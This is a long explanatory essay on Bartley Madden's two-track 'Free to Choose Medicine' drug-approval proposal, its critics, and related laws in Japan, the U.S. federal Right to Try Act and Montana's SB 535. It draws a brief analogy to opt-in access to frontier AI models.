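# Free to Choose Medicine: Bartley Madden's Two-Track Drug Approval and Opt-In Access to Frontier AI

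## Drug approval and the case against a single gate, 1962 to 2007

Free to Choose Medicine is a proposal to give American patients a second, optional route to new drugs, alongside approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell. Under the proposal, which originated with the independent researcher Bartley Madden, informed patients could buy a drug that had passed early trials, and a public database would record their results. Madden's *A Clinical Trial for the FDA's Clinical Trial Process* describes the scheme as a field experiment that would give the FDA feedback on its own trade-offs. The suggestion for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is similar. If a regulator kept new models off the market during long testing, people who knew and accepted the risks could opt in after the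 early safety tests.

Congress built the present system in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, killed 107 people. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, as Meadows (2006) recounts in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*. The check was light because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA stepped in.

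The second disaster happened mostly abroad. Thalidomide, a German sedative that pregnant women also took for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a newly hired medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it because the safety data were too thin. The American licensee had meanwhile distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients, and the agency later identified 17 American cases. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings on drug prices since 1959, now had the public's attention, and in October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The law left out his price controls but required companies to provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug works for its intended use. It also ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait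 for the FDA to approve a drug.

The studies follow a standard sequence, which the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, sets out with typical numbers.

| Stage | Who takes part | Length | Purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a safe dose and the short-term side effects | About 70% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for early signs of benefit and further side effects | About 33% |
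| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps; find rarer and slower side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplying those shares together, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III. Phase III usually relies on randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to the drug or to a comparison, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Phase III also supplies most of the safety data. A Phase I trial is far too small to reveal a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, so it does not settle whether a drug is safe, although people often speak as though it did and the later phases tested only whether the drug works.

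Some patients cannot wait for the usual approval process. Two routes offer earlier access, though both require the FDA's permission. Under a rule finalised in 1987, and now called expanded access, doctors can give promising unapproved drugs to people who have a life-threatening disease and no alternative, while trials continue. Accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, lets a company sell a drug that has shown an encouraging effect, such as shrinking a tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer. The company must confirm the benefit afterwards.

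### Visible and invisible errors

A regulator can approve a harmful drug, or it can hold back a good one. The economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok compare the consequences of these mistakes in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, on their website FDAReview.org. When an approved drug injures a child, reporters find the family, Congress holds hearings, and the officials who approved it may lose their reputations. When a child dies for want of a drug still under review, the parents probably never learn that the drug existed. A reviewer who responds to those pressures will demand more testing than would minimize total deaths. The second mistake also tends to last longer, because a bad drug on the market leads to complaints and lawsuits, while no one can trace the harm from withholding a good one.

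Much of the evidence for this account of motives is testimony. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Alexander Schmidt, then FDA commissioner, told the Senate in 1974 that he knew of no congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) likewise concluded that the agency puts too much weight on errors of commission, partly to avoid blame. AIDS patients were an exception, getting faster access after they organised and made the harm caused by waiting visible.

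*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, also on FDAReview.org, relies heavily on a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman to estimate the size of the damage. Peltzman built a statistical model of new drug introductions from 1948 to 1962, based chiefly on the size of the prescription market two years earlier, and used it to estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the new law. His estimate was 41 new drugs a year, while the actual average was 16. The study was a serious attempt at the problem, but it attributes the whole shortfall to the amendments, including any part that came from companies' own caution after thalidomide.

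Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that the FDA's extra strictness prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade and that its delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. He urged caution about the data. He also compared the FDA with foreign regulators that ran their own approval systems, so his figures bear on how strict approval should be, and hardly at all on whether to require it. Critics often cite an estimate that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could have saved ten thousand American lives a year. That example also needs care, since the drug's maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens.

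The critics' case is stronger on review times. Between about 1970 and 1993 the FDA approved drugs later than its main European counterparts, yet the share of approved drugs eventually withdrawn for safety was about 3 per cent in the United States, 3 per cent in Spain and 4 per cent in Britain. From 1992 companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Approvals sped up, and Tomas Philipson and Ernst Berndt, quoted in FDAReview.org's *Quotations*, found no significant change in the proportion of drugs withdrawn. So some of the delay did not make drugs safer. This is a reason to review the evidence faster, but it doesn't settle whether companies should have to gather less of it.

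*Quotations* also lists 35 economists who favour looser drug approval and only three who dissent. The compilers were campaigning for that conclusion, but the names include Milton Friedman, Kip Viscusi and Gary Becker, and economists who study the FDA do seem to judge it more harshly than other economists do. Bryan Caplan, quoted by Marginal Revolution, said that the public thinks the FDA is great, ordinary economists think it is pretty good, and economists who study it think it is pretty bad.

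### Tabarrok's argument from off-label use

Tabarrok also makes an argument that doesn't depend on counting deaths. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, doctors may prescribe it for any other, and nobody has to prove to the agency that it works for the new purpose. This is called off-label use. In *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000), Tabarrok cites surveys in which 56 per cent of cancer patients and 81 per cent of AIDS patients had received an off-label prescription. Propranolol, for example, was first sold as a treatment for irregular heartbeat. Doctors who gave it to heart patients with migraines noticed that the migraines stopped, and they prescribed it for migraine for years before the FDA approved that use in 1979.

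Off-label prescribing therefore follows something close to the pre-1962 rule, under which the FDA checks a drug's safety and doctors judge its benefit with the help of journals and reference guides. Hardly anyone wants to ban the practice. Tabarrok argues that if the medical profession can judge an old drug's second use without the FDA, it can also judge a new drug's first use, so the efficacy requirement should be dropped.

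The two cases differ in how much doctors know about the drug's effects on people. A drug in off-label use has normally been through Phase III for some other condition, and often through years of sale, whereas a drug fresh from Phase I may have been given to only eighty people. Sources also disagree about how well doctors judge benefit. Tabarrok holds that off-label uses typically have extensive scientific support, but *FDA Involvement in Off-Label Use* (2017) puts the share of off-label prescriptions without significant evidence at over 70 per cent. The strength of the evidence probably varies by field. A study reported on Marginal Revolution found 253 off-label uses for 43 cancer drugs, most of them strongly backed by expert panels, but cancer specialists keep unusually careful guides and the study started from a list of accepted uses.

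Tabarrok acknowledges the strongest case against off-label prescribing. In the late 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which many researchers took for a warning of cardiac arrest. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs caused cardiac arrest. About 800,000 people were taking them or closely related drugs. Tabarrok replies that off-label prescribing played only a minor part, since the FDA had itself approved the drugs based on their effect on heartbeats. That is a fair defence of off-label use, but the case also shows the danger of drawing conclusions from what doctors can see in their own patients. This matters for the free-to-choose track, which would rely on observational data from the records of people who chose their own treatment.

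Tabarrok has written about Madden on Marginal Revolution, his blog with Tyler Cowen. *FDA Dual Track Legislation Advances* (2019) credits the two-track idea to "the excellent Bartley J. Madden (note my bias)"; Tabarrok holds a chair named after Madden at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. In *The FDA and Coronavirus* (2020), Tabarrok called remdesivir, then an unapproved antiviral, a good case for Madden's approach. He compared it with chloroquine, an old malaria drug that doctors could already prescribe for Covid-19 though nobody had tested whether it worked. The comparison also turned out to illustrate the risk of using untested treatments. Doctors prescribed chloroquine's close relative hydroxychloroquine very widely in 2020, and it took randomised trials to establish that it did not help patients in hospital.

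### Becker's safety-only proposal and the defence of the 1962 rule

Becker, a Nobel laureate, opposed the efficacy requirement as part of an argument about drug prices. In a 2004 article quoted by Marginal Revolution in *Becker on the FDA* (2004), he proposed that companies be allowed to sell a drug once it met a safety standard. He argued that cheaper development would bring in small biotechnology firms that cannot afford long trials, and that competition would lower prices without price controls. Becker accepted that some sick people would try useless treatments, but he thought they could find far more reliable information than patients could in 1962. He also suggested that labels list claims supported by clinical evidence separately from those that are not. Madden's proposal is milder in one respect, because it keeps the FDA's full process for anyone who prefers to wait.

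The United States already tried a safety-only rule, from 1938 to 1962. About 4,000 of the drugs approved in those years were still on the market when panels from the National Academy of Sciences began reviewing them in 1966. The panels found only 12 per cent effective for everything their makers claimed. After further trials and much litigation, the FDA concluded that about one-third of the new drugs approved under the rule did not work. Peltzman countered that sales of useless drugs fell within months of launch, so patients wasted little money on them. Both findings can be true, because he measured spending and the FDA counted products. Still, if the market had removed ineffective drugs quickly, the panels would not have found so many on sale.

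The stronger defence of required approval is that it makes companies pay for the evidence. A Phase III trial is expensive and may end a product's prospects, and a company runs one because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. According to the FDA's history, many companies set up controlled trials for the first time after 1962. F. M. Scherer, one of the 35 economists on the FDAReview list, concedes that without a rule manufacturers might test too little, as they did before thalidomide; he would have the regulator require the tests and publish the data, then let doctors decide. Off-label use also supports this defence rather than Tabarrok's case. Tabarrok himself notes that companies will never submit most off-label uses to the FDA, because the trials cost more than approval is worth to them. When companies can sell a drug for some use without proving that it works, public bodies and universities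 have to fund the trials or the question stays open.

Only some parts of the 1962 law address what went wrong with thalidomide. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted by Econlib in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, point out that the drug failed on safety, which the law already covered, and that Congress responded by demanding proof of efficacy. They are right about the efficacy requirement, but the same law also introduced FDA oversight of experimental use, required informed consent, and ended approval by default, and these changes do fit the disaster. Hooper and Henderson argued again for approving drugs on safety alone in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2026. Lachman Consultants, in *If a Product Is Found to Be Safe, Should We Just Forget* (2026), objected that this would be a big step backwards.

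### The Abigail Alliance case

Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student, died of cancer in 2001 after trying unsuccessfully to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA in 2003. The Alliance argued that terminally ill adults with no approved option left have a right to obtain drugs that have passed Phase I. It based this claim on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking life or liberty without due process of law. In 2006 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, two to one, but the full court reversed that decision in August 2007, eight to two.

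Under the Supreme Court's test, a right that the Constitution does not name must have deep roots in the nation's history to be protected. The Alliance stressed that federal law had not generally required proof of efficacy until 1962. The majority answered that governments had regulated drugs for safety long before that, and that a drug which had passed only Phase I had not been proven safe either. The two dissenters saw an older and broader right at stake, the right to try to save one's own life, which they found in the common law of self-defence and necessity.

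The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2008. The defendant, FDA commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach, later moved closer to the plaintiffs' position. In 2012, after leaving office, he argued that the agency should approve some drugs based on safety and let companies prove efficacy after sale (Gaffney 2012, *Former FDA Commissioner*). The appeals court majority had taken no position on whether wider access would be good policy, leaving that question to the democratic process. Supporters of access turned to Congress and the state legislatures, which later passed right-to-try laws.

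## Madden's two-track design and its critics, 2004 to 2018

Bartley Madden, a retired Credit Suisse banker and policy adviser to the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Illinois, has revised his proposal several times, mainly changing how much testing a drug needs before patients can buy it. Madden (2004), in *Breaking the FDA Monopoly*, required only that a drug pass Phase I. The imaginary company in his example also had good results from a few early Phase II patients, but the rule did not require them. Buyers would sign contracts accepting the risk of harm, and companies would post patients' results on the Internet in a format set by a government agency. In the working paper that followed, Madden said explicitly that every drug would stay on the FDA's own testing track while patients bought it.

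The Heartland Institute published the book *Free to Choose Medicine* in 2010. By then Madden wanted some evidence of benefit as well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2010), announcing a talk by him, described drugs that had passed "early safety and efficacy trials". Madden and Gregory Conko, the institute's executive director, set a definite rule in *Free To Choose Medicine* (2013), requiring Phase I and at least one Phase II trial. The third edition of the 2010 book, published in 2018, is less specific, referring to initial safety trials and "preliminary efficacy data". Hemphill (2018), in *Is the Era of 'Free to Choose' Medicine Upon Us?*, a review that the Cato Institute published, takes this to mean one or two Phase II trials.

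The phrase "early safety trials" understates what the later version of the entry rule requires. But companies often run several Phase II trials, so a drug could go on sale before Phase II is finished. Some of the publicity overstates the requirement. NCPA, a think tank where Madden was a senior fellow, describes the drugs as in "late stages of clinical testing", which would normally mean Phase III.

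### How the free-to-choose track would work

The process in the 2013 paper starts when a company whose drug has passed the required trials asks to sell it on the free-to-choose track. The company can then continue towards standard approval, or put off the standard trials indefinitely and use patients' experience to plan later ones. This departs greatly from the working paper, in which the FDA's trials went ahead regardless.

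A company that entered the Free to Choose track would have to publish all its laboratory, animal and human data, including any evidence that the drug does not work, along with doses and known interactions with other drugs. It would put this information in the Tradeoff Evaluation Drug Database (TEDD) and keep it up to date, and anyone could read it through a government-supervised website. Madden had earlier noted the concern that companies suppress unfavourable results, and full disclosure would help with that regardless of the merits of the rest of the scheme.

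Before getting a prescription, the patient certifies in writing that the doctor has explained the drug is experimental. The patient also agrees to let the doctor upload details such as age, sex, health and relevant genetic markers, but not the patient's name. The doctor must then report regularly on the patient's progress, side effects and outcome. Conko and Madden specify no penalty for a doctor who fails to report.

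They wanted to keep the FDA away from the track because they expected the agency to be overprotective, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, would run TEDD. An NIH committee of physicians, patient advocates and medical experts would decide which drugs were promising enough to enter, and would remove any whose risks clearly outweighed their benefits. The committee's members would still face some of the pressure that economists blame for the FDA's caution.

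Each company would pay for its drug's records, and most patients would pay for the drug themselves, since private insurers generally don't cover experimental treatment. Congress would protect doctors from malpractice claims, and companies from claims of defective design or inadequate warning, unless they were grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong.

The last part of the design, "Observational Approval", would need further legislation. It would let the FDA approve a drug for general sale based wholly or partly on the results in TEDD. In *The Pathway to Faster Cures* (2015), published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), Madden explained that the possibility of approval would give both patients and companies more reason to join the track, since patients need insurers to pay and companies want formal recognition.

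Conko and Madden estimate that patients could get drugs up to eight years earlier. That must be an extreme case, because they also write that human trials take six to seven years on average, and a drug would spend part of that time qualifying for the early-access track. Madden later wrote of up to seven years, and Hemphill reports six.

### A patient's odds

By Hemphill's figures, of about eight drugs that enter Phase II, three go on to Phase III and one wins approval. A drug's chance of approval is therefore about one in eight at the start of Phase II and one in three after it completes Phase II. The 2013 rule would admit drugs to the free-to-choose track somewhere between these points, so of 24 typical drugs available to patients on that track, between three and eight would eventually win FDA approval.

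These odds of approval differ from the odds that a patient will benefit, because an approved drug fails to help many of the people who take it, and companies abandon some drugs for reasons unrelated to how well they work. Paolo Bianco and Douglas Sipp, two critics of stem-cell deregulation, give somewhat better odds in *Regulation: Sell Help Not Hope* (2014). They say that about 80 per cent of products that get through Phase I fail later, about half of those because they do not work well enough and a fifth because they are not safe enough. The NIH committee might also beat the average by choosing drugs well. Even so, the drug a patient buys will probably fail. A dying patient with no other treatment might reasonably accept that, but the case for buying is much weaker for a patient whose existing medicine works.

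Madden's evidence for better odds comes from the Abigail Alliance, the patients' group that sued the FDA. The Alliance had campaigned for early access to 21 experimental cancer drugs, and the FDA later approved all 21. The Alliance plainly did not pick typical drugs. If each had only a one-in-three chance of approval, independently of the others, the probability that all 21 would be approved was about one in ten billion. Even at 90 per cent each, it was only about one in nine.

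How much this record supports the proposal depends on how far testing had gone when the Alliance backed the drugs. If it backed them straight after an early Phase II trial, it showed remarkable judgement, and a committee might copy its methods. If they already had encouraging Phase III results, we can learn little from its record about drugs with much less testing. Conko and Madden, who cite the Alliance's own website, do not give the stage of each drug. Patients did wait for 21 drugs that the FDA later accepted, which is a real harm of delay.

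### How a useless drug could look good in TEDD

Madden expects the track to correct itself, because patients would see from TEDD which drugs work and move towards them. The trouble is that patients who choose a new drug may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 80 per cent of stronger patients and 40 per cent of frail patients survive a disease, whatever they take. Stronger patients are more likely to try the new drug, perhaps because they are fit enough to travel for it or have more money. (Madden himself expected the early buyers to have higher incomes.)

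| | Users | Users who survive | Non-users | Non-users who survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger patients | 800 | 640 | 200 | 160 |
| Frail patients | 200 | 80 | 800 | 320 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 1,000 | 480 (48%) |

The drug does nothing, yet its users are 24 percentage points more likely to survive than non-users. A harmful drug could also pass. If it cut survival by ten points in both groups, 62 per cent of users would survive, still more than the 48 per cent of non-users. A drug that worked could look useless if mainly frail, desperate patients bought it.

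An analyst who knew which patients were frail could compare patients of similar health, and the gap would disappear. TEDD would record health status and genetic markers to allow such comparisons, but it would not capture everything that affects survival, including some of what doctors notice about patients but don't record. A randomised controlled trial balances these unrecorded differences as well as the recorded ones. Hemphill, who is sympathetic to Madden, calls this the great value of such trials and doubts that TEDD could supply anywhere near as much information as Phase III.

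TEDD also lacks the data on the right-hand side of the table, because doctors would report on people who took free-to-choose drugs and the comparison patients would have to come from somewhere else. The surgeon David Gorski made the missing control group a main complaint in Respectful Insolence's *Right To Choose Medicine* (2017), a post for ScienceBlogs. He called Observational Approval "ludicrous" and the track "a free-for-all, full of selection bias", the distortion in the example above. He added that doctors in ordinary practice vary in how they treat and observe patients, which makes a drug's effect harder to detect. But he was glad that the scheme required a Phase II trial, and he thought TEDD could be useful alongside conventional trials, though not as the sole basis for approval.

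Gorski was also angry about a herpes vaccine that its developer, Rational Vaccines, had tested offshore without oversight from an ethics board. Madden had invested in the vaccine and had called it "a test case". The episode shows that Madden had money at stake, but it has less bearing on his design, which keeps the conventional early trials.

Madden replied three weeks later with *In Defense of Free to Choose Medicine* (2017), which relied mostly on economics. He argued that investors in a small biotechnology company may wait a decade for a return and don't know what trials the FDA will demand, so they ask for a high return or put their money elsewhere. If the company could sell its drug up to seven years earlier, capital would become cheaper, and more unusual drugs would get funding. On the science, he replied that his book weighs the merits of both kinds of evidence, that Observational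 Approval would need "exceedingly strong observational data", and that companies in many industries already learn from large sets of records.

The point about capital is a good one, but it doesn't solve the selection problem, and neither does a bigger database. With a million patients in the proportions above, the false gap would still be 24 points, and analysts would only be more confident in it. Earlier revenue also rewards whatever sells, and Bianco and Sipp note that food supplements and homeopathy earn billions without proof that they work.

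Conko and Madden's best evidence that observational data can show whether a drug works is a study of lithium in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Researchers at PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share details of their illness and treatment, used a computer program to match ALS patients who were taking lithium with similar patients who were not, then compared the course of their disease. They found that lithium made no difference, and later randomised trials had the same result.

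The study shows that careful matching can sometimes prevent the mistake in the table. But the researchers had non-users on the same website to match against, and they were studying a drug that doctors already knew well. They also wrote that such studies "are not a substitute" for randomised trials, and we know they got the right answer because other people ran those trials.

Conko and Madden also quote Joshua Boger, the founder of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, who says drugs that greatly exceed expectations are easy to spot and suggests that companies should perhaps stop working on middling ones. TEDD would probably be good enough for a drug that cures most people with a disease that used to kill nearly everyone who had it. But many useful drugs have smaller effects, and a drug can look impressive while doing serious harm, as the heart drug encainide did.

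### Fewer volunteers for trials

If patients can buy an experimental drug, fewer may join a trial where they might be randomly assigned a placebo. Patients' organisations that sided with the FDA in the Abigail Alliance case warned that early access would make both patients and manufacturers less willing to take part in trials. Conko and Madden don't really deny this, but they answer that it is wrong to sacrifice today's patients for the sake of future ones, and that the cost of trials already leads companies to abandon promising drugs.

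Madden's 2017 article gives a more practical answer. It quotes an estimate that only 3 to 5 per cent of adult cancer patients in the United States take part in trials, so most people on the free-to-choose track would not have been in a trial anyway. That helps, but the patients keenest to buy a new drug may well be those who would otherwise have volunteered to test it.

The effect on companies worries me less in the 2004 version than in the 2013 one.

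In the earlier scheme, the FDA's trials continued while patients bought the drug. Under the 2013 rules, a company with steady sales could postpone Phase III indefinitely, and would have a reason to, because the trial might destroy those sales. Respectful Insolence mentions a Heartland variant that would partly address this by requiring companies to keep working towards conventional approval.

Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute has suggested paying people to join randomised trials. In Hemphill's comparison, the present system gets information about a drug by denying it to anyone outside a trial, Madden would widen access but risk losing information, and Cannon would spend money to increase both access and information.

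### Patients' judgement, lawsuits and insurance

Many defenders of the FDA doubt that patients, or even busy doctors, can weigh the data on an unapproved drug. Conko and Madden reply that medical societies and patients' groups would study TEDD and publish advice, as they already do for off-label drug use. They add that no regulator can know how much risk a particular patient is willing to take.

Madden's example is Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug that left the market in 2005 after reports of serious side effects. In an interview with Messick, in *Desk of Bartley J. Madden author of Free to Choose Medicine*, he cited a survey in which roughly half of patients would take it despite an apparent one-in-1,000 chance of fatal complications. In the same survey, 71 per cent said they could make their own treatment choices with information from their doctor. The answers support Madden's point that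 patients differ in the risks they will accept. But those patients had an estimate of the risk, and Tysabri had already been through the FDA's full process. Early trials are too small to provide such an estimate. Craven (2025), in *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval*, reports a recent form of this objection from Patricia Zettler and other experts, who argue that selling drugs without proof of effectiveness reduces patients' autonomy because it deprives them of the evidence they need to choose.

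The limits on lawsuits raise a related difficulty. Courts had refused to enforce some contracts between doctors and patients because doctors knew so much more than their patients. Madden argued in 2004 that this would not apply to his contracts, since the company and the buyer would see the same database. But access to the same data does not give both sides the same ability to interpret it. Conko and Madden's case for immunity is more persuasive, because a company can't fully warn about side effects that nobody has discovered yet. With immunity, though, an injured patient would usually have no claim, and the company would lose one reason to be careful.

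Hemphill thinks Congress would grant such protection only if the track were limited to serious, life-threatening diseases without a cure. He suggests covering people who are likely to die within ten years and have no treatment that can manage their disease. Madden's working paper had argued for covering a wider group, including people losing their sight to macular degeneration, though by 2015 he was willing to start with life-threatening illness. Doctors would need separate protection, because state boards control their licences and might consider prescribing an unproven drug unethical.

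Insurers are the remaining obstacle. Madden expects them to pay once a drug has a good record and a low price, and Conko and Madden suggest a small trial of coverage in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. Hemphill asks why insurers would pay for drugs when they know many will not work, and whether a patient injured by one might be left with the medical bills. Observational Approval is meant to reassure insurers, but it would rely on the same records that can make a useless drug look good. Until insurers agreed to pay, access would depend on what patients could afford.

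Drug companies might hesitate too. They would still need the FDA to approve their other products, and Hemphill warns that the agency could punish companies that used the new track by slowing those reviews. He suspects this is why PhRMA, the industry's main trade association, called itself neutral on the proposal.

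## Laws that moved towards the proposal, 2014 to 2026

Japan, the US Congress and Montana have each passed laws that let patients get treatments before the usual proof that they work. No country has adopted Madden's two-track system, so experience with these laws is the closest thing to a test of his ideas.

### Japan's conditional approvals

Japan's law took effect in November 2014 and covers regenerative products, meaning treatments made from living cells or genes. The health ministry can approve a product after early trials show that it is safe and suggest that it works. This conditional approval lasts up to seven years. The company must collect results from treated patients, and then either win full approval or stop selling the product. Public health insurance pays most of the price from the start.

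Madden says that a Japanese translation of his book was instrumental in the law, but no independent account seems to support this. Accounts of the law usually start with Shinya Yamanaka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine for turning ordinary adult cells into stem cells. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government then made regenerative medicine part of its plan for economic growth, and Japanese scientists and companies lobbied for quicker approval. Officials may have read Madden as well, but the law still leaves the approval decision with the regulator, the part of the American system he most wanted to get around.

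Terumo's HeartSheet was among the first products to use the new route. It is a patch of cells, grown from the patient's own thigh muscle, that surgeons lay on a failing heart. The ministry approved it conditionally in September 2015 after a trial in seven patients, with no control group. Terumo had five years, later extended to eight, to compare its patients with similar untreated patients. In July 2024 the ministry's expert panel reviewed data on about 50 treated and 100 untreated patients, concluded that the company had not shown a benefit, and advised against full approval.

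Collategene, a gene therapy from AnGes, was meant to grow new blood vessels in the legs of people with badly blocked arteries. It received conditional approval in March 2019. AnGes applied for full approval in 2023 but withdrew the application in June 2024 because results in ordinary use had not matched the earlier trials. By the end of 2024 no product had moved from conditional to full approval, though Stemirac, for spinal cord injuries, and Delytact, for brain tumours, were still within their seven-year terms.

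The deadline, which Madden's 2013 rules lack, worked in both cases, since two products that had not been proven effective left the market. But removal was slow. HeartSheet stayed on sale for nearly nine years at almost ¥15 million per course of treatment, with patients and the insurance system sharing the cost. *Nature* had objected in a 2015 editorial that Japan was making patients pay for what were really clinical trials.

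### The Right to Try Act

In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona, wrote a model bill to give terminally ill patients access to drugs that had passed Phase I. Colorado adopted it in 2014, and Tuccille (2025) counts at least 41 states with such laws in *Texans Gain the Right To Try Individualized Medical Treatments*. David Gorski, the surgeon who attacked Madden's scheme in 2017, writes on Science-Based Medicine that Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, brought the idea to Goldwater in 2012.

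Congress passed a national version in May 2018. It covers drugs that have completed Phase I and are still in active development. The patient must have a life-threatening illness, have run out of approved treatments, and be unable to join a trial of the drug. If the company agrees to supply the drug, neither the FDA nor a hospital ethics board has to give permission. The company may charge only its direct costs, and insurers do not have to pay anything.

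Very few patients have used the law. The FDA's published summaries count drugs, not patients, and report roughly a dozen from 2018 to 2022 and a handful in 2023. The FDA handles well over a thousand requests a year under expanded access, its older programme. Donald Trump said during the 2024 campaign that right to try had saved thousands of lives, but he had no figures to support this.

The main reason is that the act removed the need for FDA permission, which the agency seldom refused. The FDA already approves about 99 per cent of expanded-access requests, according to a report that Science-Based Medicine quotes. Under either route the company has to agree first, and it often has good reasons to refuse. It may have made only enough of the drug for its trials. It can't make a profit, and a patient who gets the drug this way may not join a trial. Gorski adds that companies worry that a patient's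 death would harm their reputation and their relations with the FDA, whose approval they still need to sell the drug.

Matthew Bellina, a former Navy pilot with ALS, was one of the four patients named in the act's full title. Through the act he received NurOwn, a treatment made from his own stem cells, and he reported that he had grown stronger. In 2020 a randomised trial of nearly 200 people found no significant benefit on its main measure, and NurOwn's developer withdrew its application for approval in 2023. Bellina may have improved, but ALS progresses unevenly, and we can't tell from one patient's history whether a change came from the drug or from the ordinary course of the disease.

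Companies must report to the FDA each year how many doses they supplied, how many patients they treated and for what, and any serious side effects they know of. They do not have to report whether patients got better. The act also generally forbids the FDA from counting a bad outcome against a drug, unless the outcome is critical to judging its safety. Congress wanted to reassure companies, but these rules are nearly the opposite of Madden's plan, in which the FDA could base its approval decision on patients' records.

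### Montana's experimental treatment centres

Montana has gone much further. Its first right-to-try law, in 2015, resembled other states' laws, but a 2023 law dropped the requirement that the patient be terminally ill. The state still had no system for licensing clinics, so in 2025 the Montana Legislature narrowly passed SB 535 to create one. The law, *An Act Revising Laws Related to Experimental Treatments* (2025), lets licensed "experimental treatment centers" sell drugs and devices that have completed Phase I.

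A patient needs a recommendation from a doctor, nurse or physician assistant. The patient must also have "evaluated" the approved alternatives and agree that they are unlikely to achieve the patient's "desired health outcomes" or are impractical to get. This wording doesn't require a disease. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, an article on the longevity news site lifespan.io, explains that campaigners for longer life strongly influenced the law, since regulators do not class ageing as a disease. The state's clinic rules look a little stricter because they also require evidence that the patient has tried approved treatments, but no treatments are approved for slowing ageing.

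Under Montana's law, a drug can qualify on a good safety record from a medical institution under a recognised regulator, which may be abroad. It need not still be in an FDA-approved trial. The law is therefore looser than Madden's 2013 rules, which required at least one Phase II trial. A Phase I trial may involve as few as ten healthy volunteers (Hamzelou 2026, *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*).

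A review board must approve a treatment before a clinic offers it. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) set out the final rules in July 2026. The board must have at least five members, including a Montana doctor, a researcher who understands outcome data and an ethicist. None may have a financial interest in the clinic, but the clinic sets up or hires the board. Infinita organised the first board, which charges companies $12,500 per application. Infinita's founder, Niklas Anzinger, invests in biotechnology and runs a community in Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras. The board's members include Matt Kaeberlein, a well-known researcher on ageing, and the philosopher Jessica Flanigan, who has argued that patients have a right to medicate themselves.

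Gorski finds this first board mostly unobjectionable. He worries more about later ones, because other groups can set up their own boards, and a company that expects one board to refuse could look for a clinic that uses another. Japan has some experience with this kind of review. A separate Japanese law, also from 2014, lets clinics sell cell treatments after a committee has checked their plans, and critics have complained that some committees were too close to the clinics.

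Patients pay for the treatment, and the clinic can charge any price. Insurers do not have to cover the treatment or any complications. The clinic must spend 2 per cent of its net profit on free treatment for Montana residents or on helping them buy health insurance. WinSanTor, a small company with a drug for nerve damage, plans to charge about $1,980 for six months' supply, according to the PFS Foundation. Another company's representative told Hamzelou he would rather charge a market price. The median price of new rare-disease drugs has recently been $218,872.

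McDermott's *Kyle Faget discusses Montana’s post-Phase I drug access law* (2026) observes that this freedom to make a profit is the main difference between Montana's law and the federal programmes. Alex Tabarrok also centres his case for the law on it. In Marginal Revolution's *Montana’s SB535 and a Potential Biotech Renaissance in America* (2026), he argues that a small company could use early sales to pay for the rest of its trials, so that fewer promising drugs are abandoned for lack of money. This could well happen, but Montana's law, like Madden's 2013 rules, lets a company with steady sales put off further trials indefinitely.

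Legislators from both parties objected to the bill. The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reports that Kathy Love, a Republican, noted that the biotech industry had testified for it while private citizens had not. Melody Cunningham, a Democrat, had "grave safety concerns", particularly about the weaker duty to consider other treatments. In Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Sharona Hoffman discusses Montana passing bill* (2025), Hoffman, a law professor, called the bill disturbing and said it could endanger patients. Kaeberlein answers that people already travel abroad or visit unregulated clinics for such treatments, and that a Montana clinic with a doctor, a review board and proper records would be safer.

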